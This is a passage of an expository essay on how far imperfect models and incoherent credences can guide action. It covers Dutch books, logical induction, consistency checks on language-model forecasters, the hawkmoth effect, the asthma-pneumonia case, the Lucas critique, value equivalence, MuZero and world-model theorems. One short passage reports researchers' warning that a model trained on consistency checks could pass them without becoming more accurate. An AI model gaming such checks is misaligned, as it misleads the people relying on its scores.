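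She could obey both the evidence and the laws of probability with credences of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. But if the first suspect is guilty, her penalty would rise from 0.83 to about 1.2, so she would no longer be guaranteed greater accuracy. Pettigrew considers a reply that evidence never sets a ceiling on a credence in this way, because all evidence consists of propositions a person learns.

Even if the accuracy argument works, it doesn't show that coherent people are usually more accurate than incoherent ones. Credences of 0.01 in a wet summer and 0.99 in a dry one are coherent, but if the summer is wet, their penalty is 1.96, nearly four times the farmer's. She would do worse by relying on a coherent forecaster who knows nothing about the climate than by keeping her own credences.

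### Being less incoherent

Nobody can be fully coherent. A coherent person would have to be certain of every logical truth, and, as *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, no mechanical procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. Even credences in ordinary claims are hard to make coherent. A hundred yes-or-no claims can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method can always check quickly whether someone's credences in them obey the laws of probability.

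A person can also have good reason to be incoherent. For example, if she has no idea what the digit in the 10³⁰th decimal place of π is, a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 seems much more reasonable than 0 or 1, even though she might happen to be right if she picked one of those. But whether the digit is a 7 is a mathematical fact, so if coherence requires certainty about mathematics, her credence must be 0 or 1.

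Julia Staffel argues in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), which develops joint work with Glauco De Bona, that people who can't be coherent still benefit from being less incoherent. According to Konek's summary of her result in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, there is always a way to move incoherent credences towards coherence that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and reduce the sure loss. If the farmer lowers both credences from 0.6 to 0.55, her penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505, and her sure loss on the two bets falls from 20 cents to 10. Konek thinks Staffel's strategy needs a small change.

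Only some ways of becoming less incoherent carry this guarantee. If the farmer moved to 0.9 for a wet summer and 0.2 for a dry one, her sure loss would also fall to 10 cents, but her penalty would be 1.45 if the summer turned out dry. To be sure of benefiting, she has to move both credences in the right proportions, which may be hard when she has thousands of them. For this reason, some psychologists defend simple rules of thumb, which can give quick and fairly accurate judgements even though the judgements aren't always coherent.

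Learning can also undo the improvement. Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that updating by Bayes's theorem makes some incoherent people more coherent and others less so, depending on the data they happen to see. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.55 that a patient has a disease and 0.55 that he doesn't, which add up to 1.1. A test is positive for 80 per cent of people with the disease and 40 per cent of people without it, and she thinks there is a 64 per cent chance that it will be positive for him. If it is positive, Bayes's theorem takes her credences to about 0.69 and 0.34, which add up to 1.03. If it is negative, they become about 0.31 and 0.92, which add up to 1.22. Babic thinks views like Staffel's have a problem if a person's rationality relative to others depends this much on luck.

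### Prices for unproved claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes how a program could have reasonable credences about mathematics without being certain of every truth. It treats the program's credences as market prices for shares in claims, where a share pays a dollar if its claim is true. Each day the program announces new prices, and a separate procedure proves or disproves some more claims. Other programs, called traders, buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The program is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit the market.

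The program can achieve this as follows:

1. Each day, add one more trader to a list.
2. Give the traders on the list budgets that limit how much they can lose.
3. Combine their orders into those of a single trading firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
4. Set prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true, and halve the permitted gain each day.

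Suitable prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. If the firm would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one, it would do neither at some price in between. If the firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second and so on, its gains never add up to more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, so the limit on the firm's gains means that no trader can.

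Suppose the program priced a claim and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and owe exactly a dollar. If the program kept making this mistake with one pair of claims after another, the trader's gains would grow without limit. The standard permits sure losses only if no fast trader can keep collecting them forever, so the program must eventually stop making the mistake, though its credences may be incoherent on any particular day.

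Mistakes that don't guarantee a loss must also disappear. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if a fast method could find a pattern in mathematics that the prices didn't reflect, a trader could use it to exploit the market. If no fast method can predict distant digits of π, the price of a claim that a particular digit is 7 should settle near 10 cents. Before calculating the digit, the program will therefore have the credence that seemed reasonable for a person.

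None of this shows how good the program's credences are by any given date. The procedure is also far too slow for practical use.

### Incoherent forecasts from language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether incoherent forecasts tend to be less accurate. They asked language models separate questions about the probabilities of related events, then checked whether the answers were consistent with one another.

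Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by calculating how much a trader could be sure of gaining from a market that used the model's probabilities as prices. A trader who moves a claim's probability from p to q gains log(q/p) if the claim is true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. If a model gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6, a trader can move both to 0.5 and gain about 0.04 whichever is true. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the sure gain is about 0.01, and they counted any sure gain of 0.01 or more as a failure.

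The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 less than 1, and 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 0.1 more, but the first pair allows a larger gain, of nearly 0.06. This makes sense for someone buying insurance, because mistaking an 11 per cent risk for a 1 per cent risk can matter far more than mistaking a 50 per cent risk for a 60 per cent one.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, most of them in more than one set-up, on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also calculate Brier penalties. The table shows how closely failures on four of the ten checks, and on all ten together, tracked the Brier penalty. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

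| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Either–or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
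| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, models that failed the negation check more badly were slightly more accurate. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier penalties, not far below the combined figures in the table. A second measure of incoherence, which compares a model's answers with the random variation expected from a coherent forecaster, had higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

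Even OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues considered one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of the pairs from the websites. They warn that they tested too few forecasters to know whether the pattern will hold for later models.

They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more coherent. Their program asked a small model, GPT-4o mini, about each question and related claims, then adjusted the answers to remove the sure gain. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve them on other checks or make them more accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation check and two others by giving every event a probability of 0.5.

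Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, for comparing forecasters before anyone knows the answers. A person choosing a forecaster for a long-range plan could treat a good score as some evidence of accuracy. The score would be much weaker evidence if the forecaster were a model trained to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that such a model might learn to pass them without learning anything more about the world.

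## When a model that predicts well misleads action

People can come to harm by acting on the forecasts of a coherent forecaster with an excellent record. This is a problem for most defences of relying on a false hypothesis, because they assume that the hypothesis predicts well. But a record of success covers only certain predictions, over a certain period, while people behaved in a certain way.

### Small errors that grow

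An uncorrected GPS clock gains the same 38 microseconds every day, so engineers can calculate when the error will matter. In some systems errors grow much faster. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a student who models the fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and let q stand for r(1 − r). The student's equation is

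next week's r = 4q

The true equation is

next week's r = 3.92q + 0.32q²

(Frigg and colleagues write the true equation in a longer form, which simplifies to this one at the value they chose for its only parameter.) The two equations' predictions for next week never differ by more than 0.005, or half a per cent of the pond's capacity. A student who compared each week's fish count with his latest forecast might never suspect a problem.

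If the student forecasts further ahead, though, a small error roughly doubles each week on average, so an error of half a percentage point can grow to 64 points in seven weeks. Suppose the pond starts 30 per cent full. After four weeks his equation gives 2.2 per cent, and the true figure is 2.5. After eight weeks it gives 45 per cent when the true figure is 35, and after ten weeks it gives 4 per cent when the true figure is again 35. Halving the largest error in his equation would typically give him only one more week of useful forecasts.

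Even someone with the true equation would make bad forecasts if she couldn't count the fish exactly, because small errors in the starting number grow in the same way (the butterfly effect). She can allow for this by forecasting probabilities. She runs the equation from many starting populations that fit her count and sees how many end up in each range. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting populations and 32 ranges. The true equation gave reliable probabilities, but after eight weeks the student's probabilities hardly overlapped with them. They repeated the test from 2,048 random starting points. The student's probabilities were about right in only a quarter of the tests, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first test.

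In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith use "hawkmoth effect" to mean that a model's equations can be arbitrarily close to the correct ones without its predictions being close to what happens.

### The pond casino

In the simulation, the student then opens a casino. He takes bets on which range the population will be in four weeks later, when his probabilities still look close to the true ones. If he gives a range probability p, he pays winners 1/p pounds per pound staked, which would be fair if p were right.

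Nine gamblers each started with £1,000 and staked a tenth of their money every round. One bet only on outcomes that the student thought more likely than not, another on those with a probability between a quarter and a half, and so on down to outcomes below 1 in 256. None of them knew anything about the fish that the student didn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money, and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then ran the game from 2,048 starting points, giving the casino £1 million each time. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

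The casino loses so quickly because its errors don't cancel out. Suppose two outcomes each have a true probability of 5 per cent, and the student puts them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. A gambler who stakes £1 on each gets back an average of 56 pence from the first and £5 from the second. Winners can also bet their winnings. If only one of the 1,024 simulated populations ends up in some range, a winning £100 bet on that range would pay £102,400. If the gambler then bet a tenth of that at the same odds and won again, the casino would owe more than £10 million.

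Frigg and colleagues found that the student could protect himself by treating every outcome as having at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 5 per cent, two gamblers still made money. With 10 per cent, one did, and with 20 per cent, none did. These prices break the laws of probability. With the 20 per cent minimum, a bet that pays £1 on an outcome he thinks 95 per cent likely would cost 95 pence, and the opposite bet would cost 20 pence, which is together more than £1. But nobody can make a Dutch book against him, because he only sells bets.

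They conclude that someone whose model is imperfect should not have credences that obey the laws of probability. The simulation doesn't seem to support such a strong claim. They compare the casino to a cooperative insurer, but an insurer that treated every risk as at least 20 per cent would charge $60,000 a year to cover a $300,000 house against fire. It would do better to check its probabilities. A casino that kept records would soon notice that its thousand-to-one outcomes were happening far too often and could correct its odds, but the student never does this.

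### Whether climate models behave like the pond

Frigg and colleagues worry about forecasts such as those of UKCP09, a British project that gave probabilities for the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080. They accept that people are warming the climate, which they say basic physics and observations support.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that most of Frigg and colleagues' claims are overstated, and that the argument depends on an analogy between the pond and real models. A weather forecast starts from today's weather, but a climate projection describes how long-run averages will change if, for example, people emit more carbon dioxide, and isn't meant to depend on any particular day's weather. The pond example gives this reply some support. After 16 and 32 weeks, the student's probabilities begin to look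 like the true ones again, so he might be roughly right about how often the pond is nearly empty over many years. Frigg and colleagues accept this for the pond but see no reason to expect it in general, especially since the climate has no settled long-run pattern to return to.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, go further and deny that the effect threatens even weather forecasts. They direct much of their criticism at Frigg and colleagues' second argument, which concerns structural stability. Roughly, a set of equations is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to the equations alters their solutions only slightly. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some unstable systems can't be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues infer that people should assume a model is unstable until someone shows otherwise.

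A system counts as unstable even if only one kind of small change to its equations makes a large difference. The butterfly effect is serious because almost every small error in the starting point grows quickly. A similar claim about equations would have to cover almost all small changes to them, and Nabergall and colleagues point out that there is no natural way to measure "almost all" in a set of possible equations. Frigg and colleagues make much the same point when they reject averaging over every possible model. They also admit that nobody has proved that instability ruins probability forecasts.

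A model's structural instability may matter little. The model of a frictionless pendulum is structurally unstable, because the slightest friction turns a swing that goes on forever into one that dies away. But the owner of a good clock can still ignore friction when predicting the next few swings. Whether he can rely on an unstable model depends on how quickly its errors grow.

In the 2019 revision of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall and colleagues concede that errors in a model's equations sometimes ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but they ask how common this is and call for evidence about each case. Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that their criticisms fail and that a structurally unstable model with errors in its equations faces limits in principle. The two sides still disagree about how often realistic models behave like the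 pond and about who has to prove it.

We can largely avoid this dispute for weather forecasts, because forecasters can compare thousands of ten-day forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody has a comparable record for seventy-year forecasts of London's hottest day, so it makes sense to be cautious about them even if the general argument fails. But Nabergall and colleagues warn that the general argument would also count against much less detailed predictions. It would even cast doubt on the finding that people are causing the warming, since scientists can't observe a world without human emissions and need a model to estimate what it would be like.

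### Patients who do well because doctors treat them

A prediction can also fail because someone acts on it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the most accurate program, a neural network, assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a standard statistical method.

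Another program, which produced rules that people could read, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. If doctors had used the rule to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

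The programs estimated the probability of death given what the records showed, but the doctors needed to know the probability of death if they sent a patient home. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference like this:

P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x.

P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X equal to x.

Suppose 90 of every 100 asthma patients with pneumonia are severely ill. Doctors put these 90 in intensive care, where 5 per cent die, and send the other 10 home, where 1 per cent die. If they had sent the severely ill patients home too, 30 per cent of those would have died. Among the patients in the records who went home, the probability of death is 1 per cent. If doctors sent everyone home, it would be

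0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.271

or about 27 per cent. A program could do this calculation only if it knew how severely ill patients do at home, and the records contain no such patients. More records from the same hospitals wouldn't help.

The simple formula for expected utility assumes that the act doesn't affect which state obtains. When the act does affect the state, an agent should weight each outcome by its probability if she performs the act, P(s | do(A)). An accurate estimate of a different probability may lead her to the wrong choice.

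Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that checking a model after people start using it may not reveal the problem. Suppose a clinic gives radiotherapy to equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second survive for a year. A model learns these figures. The doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to the patients with the worse outlook, judging that it isn't worthwhile, and only 20 per cent of them survive. By the measure that gave the neural network 86 per cent, the model's score rises from 66 to 80 per cent, because it now separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply. The doctors could notice that fewer patients survive than the model predicted. But if they retrained it on the new results, it would correctly predict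 20 per cent and seem to justify withholding treatment.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy. Economists had fitted equations to past data and used them to predict the effects of a change in policy. Lucas objected that the numbers in these equations depended on how people behaved under the old policy, and that people would behave differently under a new one. A model could therefore forecast well in the short term and still be useless for comparing policies.

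Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. For years people expect 2 per cent, while actual inflation varies between 1 and 3. An economist who studies those years will find that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

and her forecasts will be excellent. The central bank then uses her equation to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent by raising inflation to 6. This works at first. But once people expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5, and the country has higher inflation with nothing to show for it.

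In the pneumonia case, the effect of intensive care on patients never changed, but the records didn't show what would happen without it. Here the relation between inflation and unemployment changed because people noticed the new policy and responded to it. If the bank had raised inflation so slightly that nobody's expectations changed, the equation would have stayed accurate.

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from people's aims and the limits on what they can do, which a new policy is less likely to change. These models often assume that people's expectations are right on average, which is false of many people. In this example, though, the false assumption correctly implies that permanently higher inflation won't reduce unemployment, while the equation that fits the data well implies that it will. So a bank choosing a policy could have good reason to prefer the model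 with the worse forecasting record.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Relations can also stop holding without anyone acting on a prediction. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, distinguishes subjects that change because people study or theorise about them from fragile relations, which hold only intermittently or briefly. Anyone who relies on a fragile relation has to ask whether the conditions that made her model work are still present.

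In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. This depends both on how well the model represents its target and on whether it suits the user, their method and the circumstances.

The student's equation is adequate for deciding how much fish food to order for next week if an error of half a percentage point doesn't matter, but not for selling four-week bets. A more accurate model would be useless to someone ordering today if it took a week to run, and it might serve her worse than a cruder one if she was likely to misread its output. If a heatwave killed half the fish, the equation might fail even for ordering food. Users who didn't build a model may find all this hard to judge. For instance, research funders increasingly expect scientists who study crop disease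 or fish stocks to use climate projections, and those scientists have to decide whether others' projections are accurate enough for their own questions.

Parker also distinguishes a model that achieves its purpose on one occasion from a model that is very likely to achieve it on occasions of a certain kind. A student who sells a single four-week bet may make money by luck. Someone deciding in advance whether to rely on a model needs it to be adequate in the second sense.

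Parker holds that evidence that a model is adequate for a purpose can come from using it for that purpose in similar circumstances and seeing whether it succeeds, or from learning whether it has the features it would need to succeed. Accuracy in other tasks counts only if it bears on one of these. The neural network's score was good evidence that a hospital could use it to identify which pneumonia patients were more likely to die than others if doctors kept treating them as before, but poor evidence about whom to send home.

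### What best justifies relying on a model again

A model's past success is enough reason to act on it when the new use is like the earlier ones. If a model has succeeded in all of 100 independent uses, its failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, since a model that failed more often would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. But the user has to know that her next use is of the same kind. The hospital had thousands of records, but almost none showed what happens to an asthma patient at home.

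A known limit on the error is more useful, because she can compare it directly with the error she can tolerate. Mary has this kind of reason to trust Newton's laws. But the limit has to apply to the prediction she is using. The student's one-week forecasts are never off by more than 0.005. Each further week can multiply the existing error by up to four and add up to another 0.005. He can therefore guarantee only that the error will be below 0.025 after two weeks, 0.105 after three and 0.425 after four. The last figure is nearly half the pond, so the guarantee gives him no reason to trust his four-week forecasts, although they are often much more accurate than that.

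An explanation of why the model has succeeded is most useful when the new case differs from the old ones. Once doctors knew that asthma patients did well because of intensive care, they could see that the rule would fail if they sent those patients home. Likewise, an economist who thinks Friedman's hypothesis about firms depends on competition will hesitate to apply it to a subsidised firm. But an explanation can be wrong, as Kirchhoff's would have been if he had thought his formula worked because the light in the opening was undisturbed.

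A limit on the error is therefore the best justification if it covers the decision at hand, but establishing one usually takes a tested explanation or a relevant record. People who have neither can sometimes create a record by acting on a small scale. A hospital could take pneumonia patients whom its doctors already consider safe to treat at home and randomly choose which to admit. If the patients sent home did as well as those admitted, the hospital would have direct evidence about sending such patients home, though still none about patients with asthma.

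## How accurate a model must be for planning

A student who only orders fish food can use a less accurate model of the pond than one who sells four-week bets. Computer scientists have proved theorems about such comparisons for programs that plan with a learned model. Some concern how false a model can be without changing the plan, and others concern how much truth a successful planner must have learned.

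### States, policies and values

The theorems describe an agent that moves through a series of states. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position in a building. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less.

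To calculate these values, a program can start with any guess about what each state is worth and improve it in rounds. In each round, it replaces its guess for a state with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average of its guesses for the states that may come next. This is a Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

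Here v is the current guess, π(a|s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. Repeated updates bring any starting guess closer to the policy's true values.

The program usually doesn't know the true r and p, so it learns a model of them. Programmers commonly fit p by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the observed moves most probable. With enough data, this method favours the model with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. By that standard, the homeowner with fifty years of weather records would have chosen the model that misled her about hail.

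### Models that lead to the same plan

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different standard. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. A program that uses only those policies and functions will make the same plans with either model.

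Suppose a robot that goes through a door ends up in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.1, but its model has these numbers reversed. If each room is worth 5, going through the door is worth 5 both in reality and according to the model, so if staying put is worth 4, the robot will correctly go through. But if A becomes worth 10 and B nothing, going through is worth 9 in reality and only 1 according to the model. The robot will then stay put and get 5 less on average, although its model is no more false than before.

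Each extra function that a model has to get right limits how false it can be. Suppose an action leads to rooms A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the rooms are worth 10, 0 and 5, the action is worth 6. A model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 also gives 6, and so does one with 0.2, 0 and 0.8. Now suppose the owner also gives the robot an errand for which B is worth 10 and the other rooms nothing. The action is worth 3 for this errand, so a model must give B a probability of 0.3 to get that value right, and the only such model that also gives 6 for the original room values is the true one.

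Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of models that are value equivalent to the true one. The true model always belongs to that set if it is among the candidates, and it is the only one left once all policies and all functions are included. If the number of states is finite, one policy for each action and as many independent functions as there are states are enough to rule out every other model.

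A program that pursues a single fixed reward doesn't need all these functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that give every policy its true value for one reward. Many false models can do this, and all of them lead to an optimal plan. For example, if clouds drift across the background of a video game without affecting the score, a model could have them drifting the wrong way. But the guarantee requires the model to give the true value of every policy that always picks the same action in a given state. If the model is wrong about only the best of these policies, the planner may overlook it.

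### How errors add up

Most learned models don't get any values exactly right, so their users need to know how much a small error can matter. Suppose that one Bellman update with the model, applied to a policy's true values, is never wrong by more than ε. A second update can carry over γ times that error and add another ε, and so on. The total error in the policy's value is therefore at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

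If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the error can reach 1. If γ is 0.99, it can reach 10, so a planner that gives a lot of weight to distant rewards needs a much more accurate model. If the limit on the error holds for every policy, the policy that looks best in the model falls short of the best policy by at most twice that limit, because the model may overestimate the value of the first and underestimate the value of the second.

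Programmers often don't know in advance which functions will matter, but they can penalise a model for its largest error about any function in a broad class. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this method ignores mistakes that make no difference to any of those functions. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the class of functions that change by at most C for each unit of distance. For this class, the largest error is C times the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability would have to move to turn the model's prediction into the truth.

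Suppose a robot will stop at the 5-metre mark, and one model predicts that it will stop at 6 metres and another at 50. If value changes by at most 2 per metre, the first model's value estimate is wrong by at most 2, while the second's could be wrong by 90. But the two models are equally bad by maximum likelihood, since both give the true stopping point a probability of zero.

### Small models trained for one use

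A perfect model would do well by either standard, but the choice between them matters when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues tested this in a 2020 paper. Their program acted at random to collect data, then learned one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence. It planned with each model, and the researchers scored the resulting policies in the real environment. The tasks were to move between four rooms, catch a falling object and balance a pole on a cart.

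The value-equivalent models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models did, especially when the models had very little capacity. In some experiments, though, the researchers trained the value-equivalent models with the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which the maximum-likelihood models did not use. In others, the researchers used only functions that the agent could represent, such as randomly generated neural networks, and value equivalence still did much better. These small test problems don't show how large the benefit would be in harder ones.

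### MuZero

DeepMind's program MuZero (2020) reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new standard in Atari video games. It plans with a model it has learned, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe as having three parts:

1. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers.
2. The second takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next list of numbers.
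3. The third uses the numbers to estimate the position's value and which moves are promising.

To choose a move, MuZero searches through possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. During training, it compares the model's predicted rewards with the rewards it received, and the predicted values and moves with targets it gets partly or wholly from its own searches. The lists of numbers the model uses to represent states don't have to match the next board or screen. Grimm and colleagues (2021) argue that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero this way also limits its model's errors about the values of policies.

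He and colleagues tested how accurate those values are. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For short sequences of actions, the models predicted the total reward almost perfectly. The errors grew with longer sequences, even when the agents followed their own policies, and were larger for sequences an agent was less likely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were bad at evaluating the same agent's later policies, so planning with an early model would not have revealed how good those policies were.

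He and colleagues then tested the models in planning, without MuZero's usual value estimates. Planning failed completely in the landing task and Breakout when the search treated every move as equally promising. When the search used MuZero's own preferences among moves, it improved on those preferences in pole balancing and landing, but not in Breakout. The researchers think the preferences help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. MuZero's model may therefore be adequate for comparing moves that MuZero would probably consider anyway, but not for finding a very different way to play. The pneumonia programs had a similar limitation, because they learned from patients whom doctors had treated in the usual way.

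### Agents that achieve many goals

A world model is an AI system's learned representation of how its environment changes, including in response to its actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. Some researchers had hoped to build general agents without one.

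Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. Then someone who sees only what the agent chooses when given different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

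√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, this is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one needs about twice as many sub-goals for the same guarantee.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a door opens with a probability of 0.7 each time a robot pushes it. A tester tells the robot to do one of two things:

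- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times, or
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely outcome. The door has a 35 per cent chance of opening at most six times, and a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times. A perfect robot will therefore press the blue button when r is 6 or less and the red one when r is 7 or more. The tester can work out from this switch that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect robot may press the wrong button when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise.

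Ordinary plans can depend on comparisons like the ones in these goals, though the goals may seem artificial because setting one is close to asking the robot for a probability. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer, and should choose whichever is more likely to get the machine fixed. The proof also uses only a small number of the possible goals.

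The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions and requires competence at fewer goals. For agents that choose at random, the first version of the new result requires δ to be below one half. Both results show that someone else could reconstruct a world model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses its world model to plan.

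The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error can be about 0.006 when n is 51, which is about six times P. Even when n is 5,001, the error can be more than half of P. An agent could therefore be competent at many goals but estimate the chance of a rare accident very poorly.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need accurate probabilities. Suppose a robot has to leave a room in one step and can try either of two doors. It should choose the door that is more likely to open, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1, so it needs to know only which probability is larger. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the size of the probabilities.

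The researchers also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the probabilities the researchers recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Agents that are competent at only some goals

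The theorem's condition is hard to meet for long goals because small failures accumulate. If an agent is 99.9 per cent as likely as the best agent to achieve each sub-goal, it will achieve a goal with 5,001 sub-goals only 0.7 per cent as often as the best agent. The error bound for P = 0.5 then rises from 0.01 to about 0.12. The lowest error bound for this agent is about 0.04, which comes from goals with around 1,000 sub-goals.

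Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that this problem is general. If an agent chooses only by its current state and isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, some sufficiently long goal makes it fail more often than that. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent passes the test, and δ is below one half, its choices fix P to within

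1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the new limit is just under 0.01, about a tenth of the earlier one. But if δ is 0.1, the new limit stays above 0.03 however large n is, while the earlier one keeps shrinking. The new result is therefore most useful for agents that are nearly perfect at a few moderately long tasks.

The test also requires the tester to already know P or have a good estimate of it, because she has to check that P falls in the range implied by the agent's choices. She could use the test to inspect an agent in a simulator, but not to discover the probabilities of an unfamiliar environment.

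Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went round in circles when its task was to write on the paper. This is to be expected, since the test had selected places where the agent's choices fitted the true probabilities. But the first task shows that a planner can succeed with a world model that is badly wrong in places its route avoids.

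### One purpose or many

MuZero plays very well with a model that is unreliable about moves it seldom makes. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that can achieve many goals, because MuZero pursues only one reward in each game. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) connect the two lines of research by asking how many goals it takes to determine a world model. They use the agent's estimates of value, whereas Richens and colleagues use only its choices.

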